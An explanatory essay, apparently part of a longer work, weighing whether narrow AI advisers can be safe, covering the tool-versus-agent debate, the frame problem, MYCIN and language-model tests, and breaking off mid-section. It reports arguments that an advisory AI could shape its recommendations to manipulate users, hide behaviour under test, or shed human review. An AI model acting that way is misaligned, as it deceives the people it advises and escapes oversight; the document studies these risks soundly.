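# Does useful decision support require general models of the world?

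## The hope for narrow tools and the objection to it

A decision support system gives information or recommendations to a person making a decision. These systems differ greatly in how much information they need. One program estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the patient's pulse, temperature and blood results. An adviser whom a doctor asks, "Should this patient go home tonight?" needs more than the blood results. The answer may also depend on whether the patient's house has stairs, whether the patient's daughter is home to help, when the pharmacy closes and whether the patient tends to play down pain. Nobody could list in advance everything that might affect the answer.

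Some people hope to keep artificial intelligence (AI) safe by building narrow tools that advise people instead of general systems that act. The question about going home shows why others doubt this will work. If good advice on important matters needs broad knowledge of the world and of people, then a useful tool will have much of what makes general systems worrying.

A few terms recur in this dispute. The sepsis program is a statistical model, which its makers fitted to structured data to predict one defined outcome. It has no general knowledge. A general model, such as a frontier language model, learns from very broad data and can be used for many unrelated tasks. A specialised model is a model or product for one field, often a general model with extra training or a restricted set of sources. A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict how its surroundings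 will change, including in response to actions. A user model represents the beliefs, aims, skills or likely reactions of the person the system advises. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

### Three senses of "narrow"

People who argue about narrow tools often mean different things by "narrow". A system has narrow knowledge if it has learned about only one domain. It has a narrow task if it answers one fixed kind of question, whatever it knows. It has narrow authority if it can only give advice and cannot act on the world. A system can be narrow in one of these senses and broad in another.

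| System | Knowledge | Task | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that outputs a sepsis risk | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| General language model that a hospital uses only to summarise discharge letters | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
| High-frequency trading program that places its own orders | Narrow | Narrow | Broad |
| Chat assistant that can only reply in text | Broad | Broad | Narrow |
| General model with control of a user's email and bank account | Broad | Broad | Broad |

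Narrow knowledge should keep dangerous abilities out of the system altogether. A model trained only on vital signs cannot help anyone design a pathogen, and it has no representation of the doctor that it could exploit. It also lacks situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers train and test it, and the setting it runs in. Without that knowledge, a system cannot tell a test from real use and adjust its behavior accordingly.

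Restricting a system to a narrow task protects against surprises. When there is one kind of question and a known way to mark the answers, testers can measure the error rate before anyone relies on the system. But the hospital's letter-summariser still contains everything that the underlying general model learned, and someone who obtains the model can remove the restriction, sometimes cheaply. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

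If a system has narrow authority, a person must approve its output before it takes effect. How much this protects against bad advice depends on whether the person can recognize it and whether they keep checking over time.

### The objection in premises

The case against relying on narrow tools runs as follows.

1. The most valuable advice concerns open-ended decisions, in which nobody can list the options or the relevant facts beforehand.
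2. Good advice on open-ended decisions needs broad models of the world and of people.
3. A system with such broad models brings the hazards that narrowness was supposed to avoid.
4. Therefore narrowness offers little safety where advice matters most.

The premise about value is empirical, though it includes a judgement about what counts as valuable. It could well be false for science. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, answers a closed question, and its answers are very valuable. The premise about breadth is partly conceptual, because if any fact might matter to a decision, an adviser with a fixed stock of facts will sometimes miss one that does. How often this happens, how much harm it does, and whether a person can supply what the machine lacks are empirical questions. The hazard premise is also mostly empirical, since it concerns what broad systems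 will do or enable.

The final step of the argument is conceptual, and it is where the argument can most easily go wrong. A need for broad models is a direct objection only to narrow knowledge, since an adviser could know about everything and still have no power to act. The conclusion follows only if broad knowledge is dangerous even in a system that only advises, or if people cannot keep a system's authority narrow in practice. Much of the debate since 2012 has been about these two possibilities.

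### From "tool AI" to today's advocates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known version of the hope for narrow tools in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about advanced AI. His model, in the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was Google Maps. The program scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver may use or ignore. Karnofsky wrote that a tool and an agent differ in one instruction. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. The agent then executes that action, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a person, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. He expected that programmers could leave out the execution step, since they can usually separate it from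 the calculation. If the tool needed more data, it could report that and the reason, and people would decide whether to collect it.

Karnofsky proposed an artificial general intelligence (AGI) running in "tool mode". It would have broad knowledge and a broad task, and only its authority would be narrow. He could therefore grant that good advice needs broad models. He disputed the premise that such models are hazardous, because he thought a system that only scores options and displays them would have no reason to deceive anyone.

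Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He criticized a short piece of pseudocode that Karnofsky had written in a discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function U. For each possible action a, it predicts an outcome f(a, D) from a fixed body of data D. It then reports the action for which U(f(a, D)) is highest. Yudkowsky listed four parts that Karnofsky had named without explaining how they work: the grasp of what the user wants, the world model, a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and a function that explains the result. An agent needs nearly all of these parts too, and Yudkowsky wrote that the "insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides" in the two kinds of system.

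Two of the four parts, the planner and the explaining function, worried Yudkowsky in particular. The planner cannot try every action, so its answer will depend on which actions its search finds easily as well as on U. Rubik's Cube shows how hard such a search can be even when the effect of every move is known exactly. By his account, it took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. The explaining function is worse. The full explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If the designers then require plans that people can understand, the program will be choosing among outputs by their effect on somebody's mind.

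Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader to show what may go wrong. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide. The program's criteria count this as a success because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. Scoring the system on good outcomes instead of accurate predictions replaces this problem with another, since a false statement may lead the patient to the outcome that scores best.

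A comment under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* points out that the prediction f might mean "what happens if people carry out this action" or "what happens if the program prints this recommendation". In the second case, the user's reaction is part of the outcome, and this favors whatever wording produces the best reaction. *Tools versus agents*, an essay on the same proposal, describes an extreme case in which the program keeps revising its list of plans in light of how people will respond, until only one irresistible plan is left. A sepsis score avoids this problem because it contains no model of the user. The adviser on going home has more difficulty avoiding it, because the quality of its advice depends partly on whether the patient will take the tablets, or come back if the fever returns, and that depends on how the patient responds to the advice.

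These examples assume a program that searches explicitly for the highest score. Language models instead learned largely by imitating human text, and they take requests much less literally than the imagined planner does. Participants in a 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, pointed out that ChatGPT generally brought common sense to plain requests, which the older stories about runaway optimisers had not led them to expect. The suicide example is therefore a stronger objection to Karnofsky's pseudocode than to a present-day chatbot. The worry about users' reactions is more relevant to chatbots, because developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers.

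Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls that he had thought it a likely reason why AI experts seemed unworried, but came to think that they had no such reason. A longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds two technical points. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning had also made it very hard to see how a system reaches its results, and his tool depended on that transparency. Both points bear on whether anyone can build the tool he described, but don't imply that it would be dangerous once built. He still saw some potential in the approach.

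*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, raises a different objection, that even a safe tool may not remain a tool because agents will outcompete it. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision, no improvement to the software can make the whole process more than twice as fast, and a rival who drops the approval step wins. Agents should also learn better, since they can choose which data to gather. The people who still review decisions check less as their trust grows. Branwen's commercial prediction has been largely right, since AI companies have turned their general models into agents. This is evidence that the market rewards agents, but a law might still be able to keep tools from becoming agents.

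Today's advocates accept much of this and so argue for policy. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, makes the case in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human (2025). He would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would permit much else, including capable general "oracles" that only answer questions. He would also permit systems built from several limited components, an idea related to Eric Drexler's proposal to supply AI as many separate services. He answers "a clear...maybe" to whether people could manage such powerful tools, and lists personalised persuasion and easier access to weapons expertise among the remaining risks. Interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), he conceded that for some abilities the practical route may be to build a general system and then tell it to do the specific task.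 A program that could write only poetry, for example, would be hard to make.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told an audience in Lisbon that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" (Nextgov, *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, 2024). In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he defines tool AI as any AI that stays under human control and serves particular human aims. This covers self-driving cars, which have wide authority on the road, and would cover AGI if someone learned to control it. Because control is part of the definition, we can't use it to tell whether a broad adviser would be a tool. Tegmark leaves that question to safety standards that would demand numerical guarantees, like those regulators already require for jet engines.

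The best case for narrow tools requires only that the person and the tool together know everything that bears on a decision. Aguirre remarks that nuclear physics does not need an AI physicist, because physicists exist and can use better instruments. Similarly, the doctor knows about the stairs and the daughter, and the program supplies one number that the doctor could not have worked out. Where that division of labour fails, people can consult a general adviser without giving it the power to act. Even Yudkowsky may accept the narrowest systems. In their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares call for a halt to large-scale general AI development, possibly with an exception for systems like AlphaFold, according to Wikiwand's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

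Defenders of the objection can reply that advice is most valuable when the person could not have reached it alone, which is also when they are least able to check it. Denying the system the power to act then protects very little, because the person will carry out a plan that nobody has properly examined. Some of the danger would also exist even if the system never misbehaved. Nielsen argues that deep understanding of reality is inherently dual use: quantum mechanics led to modern materials and medicine, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A system that understands biology well enough to give excellent advice on vaccines can also advise a poisoner, even if it cannot act itself.

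### What would count as evidence

The objection is stronger if general models give better advice than narrow ones on real decisions, especially if their advantage grows as the questions become more open-ended. It is weaker if a doctor with a good risk score decides as well as one with a general adviser. Few studies make that comparison directly, so most of the evidence is relevant to only one premise at a time.

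Philosophical argument can show that no fixed list of relevant facts will cover every case, but not how often the missing fact matters. A mathematical proof can establish that any system which decides well across a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. The proof holds only under its assumptions and doesn't establish whether a hospital ward or a ministry needs so wide a range. Comparisons on expert questions isolate a model's knowledge, but the examiner has already chosen the relevant facts and included them in the question. In live forecasting tournaments, a model cannot have memorised the answers because nobody knows them yet, though a forecast is only one part of advice. Records from deployed tools reveal failures that laboratory tests miss, but usually lack a comparison group. Randomised trials include one and can show whether a tool changed decisions or outcomes, though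 only for the product and users in the trial.

Useful tests of the hazard premise vary one kind of breadth and hold the others fixed. If a model with wide knowledge and no power to act still misleads its users or helps them do serious harm, the objection stands. If the trouble appears only once the same model can act, then limiting its authority was what prevented the harm, and an adviser's knowledge does not need to be restricted. Such experiments often rely on contrived situations. A failure shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is, and a clean result covers only the situations tested.

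## The philosophical argument: the frame problem and the MYCIN example

The idea that good advice needs open-ended knowledge is much older than the dispute about tool AI. It grew out of a technical problem researchers encountered in the 1960s when they tried to make computers plan by logical deduction.

### The frame problem in logic

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program that could prove a plan would work before carrying it out. Their example in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) was a telephone call, in which someone looks up a number, dials it and gets into conversation. Their proof failed at an unexpected step. Nothing in the premises implied that a person who owns a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the book, so they had to add this as a premise.

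The frame problem arises because a logical description of an action states only what the action changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple case. A red object stands in a house. One rule gives the object's colour after someone paints it, and another gives its position after someone moves it. If a robot paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, we expect it to be blue when it gets there. The two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they leave open whether moving it changed its colour. For the rules to imply that it is still blue, the programmer has to add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

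A program with n actions and m changeable facts may need up to mn of these statements. A small hospital program with 20 actions and 100 changeable facts could need 2,000, and each new action could require another 100. Most would be as trivial as "taking a blood sample does not move the bed".

The logician Raymond Reiter found an economical way round this by writing one axiom for each fact instead of one for each pair. His "successor state axioms" have the following form:

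*A fact F holds after an action a if and only if a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make F false.*

For example, a patient has a catheter after an action if the action was inserting one, or if the patient already had one and the action was not removing it. This single axiom covers all 20 actions, so 100 such axioms replace up to 2,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved" by this and other methods.

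Reiter's approach depends on the designers knowing every action that can insert or remove a catheter. If a confused patient pulls it out and the designers never listed that event, the program will go on treating the catheter as in place. Designers can complete such a list for a chess program, but they can't be sure of completing one for a hospital ward.

### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

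Actions also have conditions for success, and these are just as hard to list. McCarthy called this the qualification problem and gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However many conditions the programmer adds, somebody can think of another. McCarthy and Hayes had already noticed the same problem in their telephone call example, where the page with the number may be missing, the caller may be blind, or the person at the other end may suddenly fall ill.

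People manage everyday tasks by assuming that nothing is wrong until they learn otherwise. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. This never happens in ordinary deduction. McCarthy's formal version, circumscription, lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those its facts imply.

How safe that assumption is depends on where the problem came from. McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, discussed the old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A solver who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream has misunderstood the puzzle, because by convention it contains only what its text implies. At a real river, the solver could only guess that there was no bridge. McCarthy had made the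 same point about advice in an earlier note, *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972). Someone advising real missionaries would want to know whether there was a bridge, while someone reading the puzzle would not ask.

Like someone solving a written puzzle, a narrow tool works only with the facts it is given, which its designers chose beforehand. This is harmless if they chose well and the world doesn't change. But a doctor deciding whether a patient can go home may need to consider facts that nobody selected in advance.

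### How does anyone find the relevant fact?

Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for a broader question. Daniel Dennett introduced it in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and it is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones when its bomb goes off.

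The first robot knew the fact it needed, that the bomb was on the wagon. Dennett concluded that even complete knowledge with correct probabilities is not enough. The second robot could have known the exact chance that the wheels would squeak and that the door would open inwards, and still not have found the one probability that mattered soon enough. Dennett wrote that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless it can find the right piece of knowledge at the right moment. The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, similarly defined the problem as the difficulty of explaining how systems can be sensitive to relevance when relevance depends on context.

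Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought the frame problem was central to rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot must update its record of where the cup is, and also of where the spoon is if the cup held one. Checking every stored fact would take far too long if the robot knew anywhere near as much as a person. If it updates only the facts that bear on its goal, it may miss the spoon. The designers also can't fix in advance which facts are relevant, because relevance depends on the task. The fact that the cup can now be filled matters if the robot is making tea, while the bare patch of shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard.

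Rules for recognizing the context would need further rules for deciding which features of the context matter. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, thought this regress had no end. Fodor argued that no one could correctly decide in advance what is relevant to a belief, because anything a person knows might turn out to bear on it, just as evidence from any field might bear on a scientific theory.

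One reply is that people miss relevant facts too. They reason with limited time and memory, so a machine that sometimes overlooks the spoon does no worse than they do. Fodor answered that people usually choose well which facts to consider, and that this reply doesn't explain how. He seems right about psychology, but his point matters less for decision support, because a tool can be useful before anyone has explained the human mind. The encyclopedia notes that researchers who only want better programs can ignore Fodor's objection, and that the older kind of AI succeeded in domains such as chess, where the potentially relevant facts are fixed and known.

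So the argument does not count against the sepsis score. Even where the relevant facts are not fixed, a list that fails once in ten thousand patients may be better than the doctor's memory.

### MYCIN and the patient with cholera

McCarthy applied these ideas to MYCIN, a program researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN was an expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge of one domain. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes how it worked and where it failed.

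MYCIN began a session by asking for the patient's name, age and sex. It then asked about suspected bacteria and sites of infection, symptoms such as fever or headache, and laboratory results. The doctor typed single words or standard phrases, so the program did not have to understand free English. MYCIN chose its questions and actions using rules, each with a pattern and an action. It compared a rule's pattern with the facts in its database. If the pattern matched, the program filled in the rule's variables, for instance with the name of a particular bacterium, and carried out the action. If not, it tried another rule. MYCIN used this process to recommend a course of antibiotics. It attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses and offered to explain its reasoning so that the doctor could decide whether to accept the advice.

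According to McCarthy, when MYCIN was used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease whom the testers asked to work in the same way.

McCarthy criticized MYCIN's ontology, the set of things its variables could stand for. It included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN collected many facts about the current patient, but none of its variables could stand for a patient, so it never compared one patient's infection with another's. This would have made it hard to modify the program to learn from its cases.

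If a doctor told MYCIN that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over, because cholera kills through loss of fluid, which continues while the drug is working.

*Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the lecture, explains why the program could not catch this mistake. Its rules went straight from findings to a treatment, without predicting what would happen to the patient. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of each treatment, but only their conclusions went into the program. MYCIN therefore could not answer "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" Nor could it predict when the patient would probably be ready to go home. To do that, it would have needed some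 kind of world model that could represent an infection, a drug and a loss of fluid as processes happening at the same time. McCarthy added that an advanced MYCIN might also need to represent the patient's beliefs, since some people will not take a foul-tasting medicine unless they are convinced they need it.

McCarthy wrote that MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user has some and understands the program's limits. A doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. In the discussion after the lecture, printed in *Common Sense Reasoning*, he insisted that the need for common sense "is not a truism", because MYCIN and chess programs are useful without it. He thought it was unclear whether MYCIN itself needed common sense, but that many other kinds of programs would be useless without it.

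### Does the tool need the knowledge, or only the doctor?

The cholera example shows that somebody has to know about dehydration. It would show that the program needs that knowledge only if the doctor didn't supply it. But any competent doctor knows that a cholera patient needs fluids. The doctor is unsure about antibiotics, which is what MYCIN is good at, so each supplies what the other lacks.

Relying on the doctor's general knowledge fails when the doctor doesn't realize that a fact is relevant and the program has no question about it. Milk, for example, reduces the absorption of tetracycline. Suppose a doctor knows that the patient drinks milk with every meal but has forgotten the interaction, and the program has no question about diet. The doctor has no reason to mention the milk, and the treatment may fail without an obvious mistake by the doctor or the program. Knowing the fact isn't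 enough, because someone must also know that it is relevant, and people often consult an adviser because they don't know what is relevant.

The designers could add a question about milk and a rule that cholera patients need fluids. For a narrow domain, such patches may be enough, but patching gets harder as the program grows. McCarthy observes in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985) that such systems work because someone has debugged their particular collection of facts, and that adding another true fact can make a system that drew only true conclusions start drawing false ones. Dennett asked when designers should give up on patches and try another approach, and thought nobody had a good rule for deciding this in advance.

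The arrangement works less well for cases that are new to everyone. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and the program responded to any unfamiliar bacterium with "unrecognized response". This failure was fairly safe, because the doctor knew to look elsewhere. The cholera answer was more dangerous because MYCIN had the bacterium in its vocabulary and so produced what looked like a complete prescription. A new disease is most dangerous to a narrow tool's users when its signs happen to match an old rule.

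Broad knowledge would not have enabled an adviser to identify a bacterium that nobody had discovered, but it might have helped link the cases. Legionnaires' disease got its name from a 1976 outbreak among people who had attended the same convention in Philadelphia. An adviser that could compare patients and had some information about hotels might have detected what they had in common. MYCIN had no variable for a patient and no concept of a hotel. Human investigators did make the connection, however, so even this case does not prove that the adviser must make it.

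A person may also fail to fill the gap because of time pressure. Dennett remarked that a creature which could solve any problem in a million years would not be intelligent, because knowledge has to be available when it is needed. A doctor with an hour can think about the patient's diet, travel and home, but with only four minutes may act on the recommendation without doing so. Time pressure can also favour the narrow tool, if using a single number takes less time than a conversation with a general adviser.

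Someone in McCarthy's audience argued that at least two of the three parties involved in using MYCIN (the program, the physician and the patient) must have common sense for the patient to be safe. If only one has it, the questioner said, that one should be the patient, who can get up and leave. If only the program has it, its common sense will go unused in the long run. McCarthy replied that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense when using MYCIN.

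The rule is a rough guess about redundancy that nobody has tested, but it helps separate the cases. A sensible doctor and an alert patient already make two, so a narrow program is enough. If the patient is unconscious or a small child and no relative is present, the program has to be the second. The same is true when a patient consults a program at home without a doctor, which was hardly possible in 1984 but is now common.

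So the argument supports a weaker version of the premise that good advice on open-ended decisions needs broad models. The person and the tool together need open-ended knowledge. The tool itself needs it to the extent that its users are hurried, alone, or lack the same knowledge the tool lacks.

### Language models and the frame problem

For decades, until language models arrived, the obvious objection to a broad adviser was that nobody could build one. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes how these models gained a vast store of everyday causal knowledge from training on text, such as that slippery floors cause falls, although they learned it as associations in language and not through experience. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they have sidestepped the frame problem. A classical planner has to search through everything that could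 logically happen, whereas a language model goes directly to the continuations that were most relevant in similar contexts in its training data, so it never has to list the irrelevant ones as Dennett's third robot did.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) is more sceptical. It argues that the frame problem returns as a "prediction frame problem", because nobody can enumerate the contexts in which people use language, and a model remains tied to the data it learned from. This seems too strong if it means that models cannot cope with new contexts at all, since they often respond sensibly to situations that no one has written about before. But models learn what is usually relevant, so they could still fail when a familiar-looking question depends on an unusual fact.

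Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the frame problem into a test. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide and gives it ten facts, including a building that could collapse at any moment, a delayed train and mimosa in bloom. The model must say which of them affect the route to the library. It is then told that a path has closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum, and must revise its plan. Oka ran the test five times on each of 13 models and scored the answers on six criteria. Several of the large commercial models did consistently well, while results for the small open models varied. This shows that models can sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones when someone has already listed them, but Fodor asked how to think of a relevant fact that isn't on the list.

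A joke question from early 2026 comes closer to that. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer depends on the unstated fact that the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times under each of six conditions.

| What the model received besides the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
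|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role, and facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway | 6 |
| The role, and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result in order | 17 |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 19 |
| All of these, and some retrieved background | 20 |

Making the model write down the task before answering helped far more than giving it the missing fact. With the instruction alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes and as getting the person there in the three failures. Like Dennett's first robot, the model had the knowledge it needed but did not use it. The experiment covers only one question and one model. However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instruction produced correct answers only 0–30% of the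 time when placed inside a 60-line prompt from a working product.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in a much larger test. Each of its 1,145 questions contains a plan that cannot work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, along with numbers that suggest a calculation. To pass, a model has to object to the plan. Of the 12 models tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, did so on 54.8% of the questions, and eight did so on less than 30%. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went along with the plan anyway on 44% of the questions. When asked about the relevant fact without the distracting task, models could often supply it, and simple changes to the prompt removed much of the gap.

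These figures don't estimate how often language models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers kept questions that had caused failures. Models with stronger general reasoning also did better, and newer models than these twelve are now available. Still, the results count against the idea that broad knowledge alone makes a good adviser. A general model has the representations of death, dehydration and the journey home that MYCIN lacked, but it can still fail to use them.

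That is why the person remains useful. After wrong answers to the bare question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. But a user has to notice what is missing before asking such a question. Everyone knows that a car wash needs a car, but a patient who asks whether to take two medicines together may not know what the answer left out.

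## Mathematical results on when good decisions need a world model

A doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics may want a machine to provide only the probability that the patient has an infection. Decision theory shows when that probability is enough, and this is the clearest mathematical case for narrow tools. A separate line of theorems, which began in 1970, seems to show that anything that decides well must contain a model of the world, and people often cite these theorems as proof of that claim.

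### When one probability settles the choice

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, gave doctors a rule for acting on an uncertain diagnosis. In the simplest case, the doctor can treat or not treat, and no further test is available. The patient either has the disease or does not, so there are four possible results. Each has a utility, a number that measures how good it is. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the rule from two differences between these utilities:

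- B, the benefit, is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it.
- H, the harm, is how much better off a healthy patient is without treatment than with it.

If p is the probability of disease, treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. Treatment is the better choice when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

*Treat if p > H / (H + B).*

With B = 9 and H = 1, the threshold is 0.10. A patient with a 0.15 probability of disease should have the treatment, because the expected gain of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 exceeds the expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The program that supplied the 0.15 does not have to model drugs, side effects or the patient's life.

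Now suppose the drug works less well in this patient, so that B falls to 3. The threshold rises to 0.25. The expected gain falls to 0.45 while the expected loss stays at 0.85, so the patient should no longer have the treatment. Yet the probability tool still gives 0.15 and is just as accurate as before.

The patient's preferences can have the same effect. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If B is 9 but this patient minds the side effects three times as much as usual, H becomes 3 and the threshold is again 0.25. Thresholds also vary widely between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on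 the lung.

The rule changes when the doctor has a new option, such as a test. Pauker and Kassirer then replace the single threshold with two. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. Suppose a perfectly accurate test harms the patient by 0.1 in the same units, with B = 9 and H = 1. Testing is better than doing nothing when 9p > 0.1, or p is above about 0.01. It is better than immediate treatment when (1 − p) × 1 > 0.1, or p is below 0.9. The patient with p = 0.15, whom the first rule would have treated, should now have the test.

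Someone also has to know what the probability refers to. Doctors give anticoagulants to people who have had a blood clot to prevent another one. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that if the "disease" is the next clot, the ordinary rule counts the clot twice, once in the probability and again in the utilities. They treat the underlying condition as certain and derive a threshold for the risk of another clot, equal to the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of clots it prevents. If a drug prevented 80% of clots and its side effects were as bad as a 2% risk of a clot, treatment would be worthwhile when the risk of another clot was above 2.5%. A doctor could still make the wrong choice by applying the wrong threshold to a perfectly accurate risk score.

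One number is therefore enough only when someone else has fixed the options and the values. This is common in medicine, where clinical trials supply much of what doctors need to estimate B and H. Those estimates already include predictions about what happens to patients with and without the drug. The narrow tool can work without a world model because people used their own world models to set the threshold.

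### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, such as the part of a cow's brain that controls its blood temperature. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it made the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

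Conant and Ashby proved this by showing that a regulator is not optimal if, in some state of the system, it sometimes takes one action and sometimes another that leads to a different outcome. Shifting probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the outcomes' overall probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy of the outcomes. An optimal regulator may still vary its actions in a given state, but only among actions that lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing worse. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed action for each state of the system. They called this correspondence between states and actions a model.

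This is much weaker than the title. The fixed action could be the same in every state, and the "model" would then contain no information about the system. A comment under John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. Cleaning them sometimes works and sometimes fails, so the outcome varies. A regulator that does nothing gets filthy streets every day, an outcome with the lowest possible entropy, so it qualifies as a good regulator and a model of the city. Another commenter replied that "good" here only meant keeping things regular, which is a fair reading of the paper but makes the theorem less relevant to good advice. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they considered these needlessly complex.

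Wentworth's repair, which replaces low entropy with high expected utility as the regulator's goal, is more useful for the question about advisers. In the first version, described in *A generalization of the good regulator theorem*, the best regulator without unnecessary randomness acts only on the probabilities it should assign to the system's states, given what it has observed. In the full version, the regulator first sees some data and has to store whatever it will need, and a second input then determines which decision it faces. If every difference in what the data imply about the system could change the best decision for some second input, the regulator has to store everything the data reveal about the system.

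A sepsis program answers a question fixed in advance, so it can reduce a patient's records to one number and discard the rest. An adviser who may next be asked about going home, changing a drug or telling the family must keep more of the records. This is the breadth premise in mathematical form, and how much the adviser must keep depends on how varied the later questions are.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every regulator, but with a weaker meaning of "model". A regulator in their sense keeps things within a set of good states, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. They showed that an observer can always interpret such a system's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that the system updates when its sensors receive new input. The beliefs may be trivial, and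 Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why some simple robots do their tasks with no apparent model. If even a thermostat can have a model in this sense, the theorem gives no reason to think an adviser needs a broad one.

### Causal models and changing conditions

A thermostat can be simple partly because the relation between heating and temperature in its room stays much the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what information a system needs to keep making good decisions when conditions change. Researchers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the cases it is used on.

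They describe the world as a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some of these variables influence the outcome that matters. A shift is an intervention on one or more variables, such as setting a variable to a fixed value or adding noise to it. The decision-maker learns which shift has occurred but cannot practise under the new conditions. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible decision rule minus the expected utility of its own rule.

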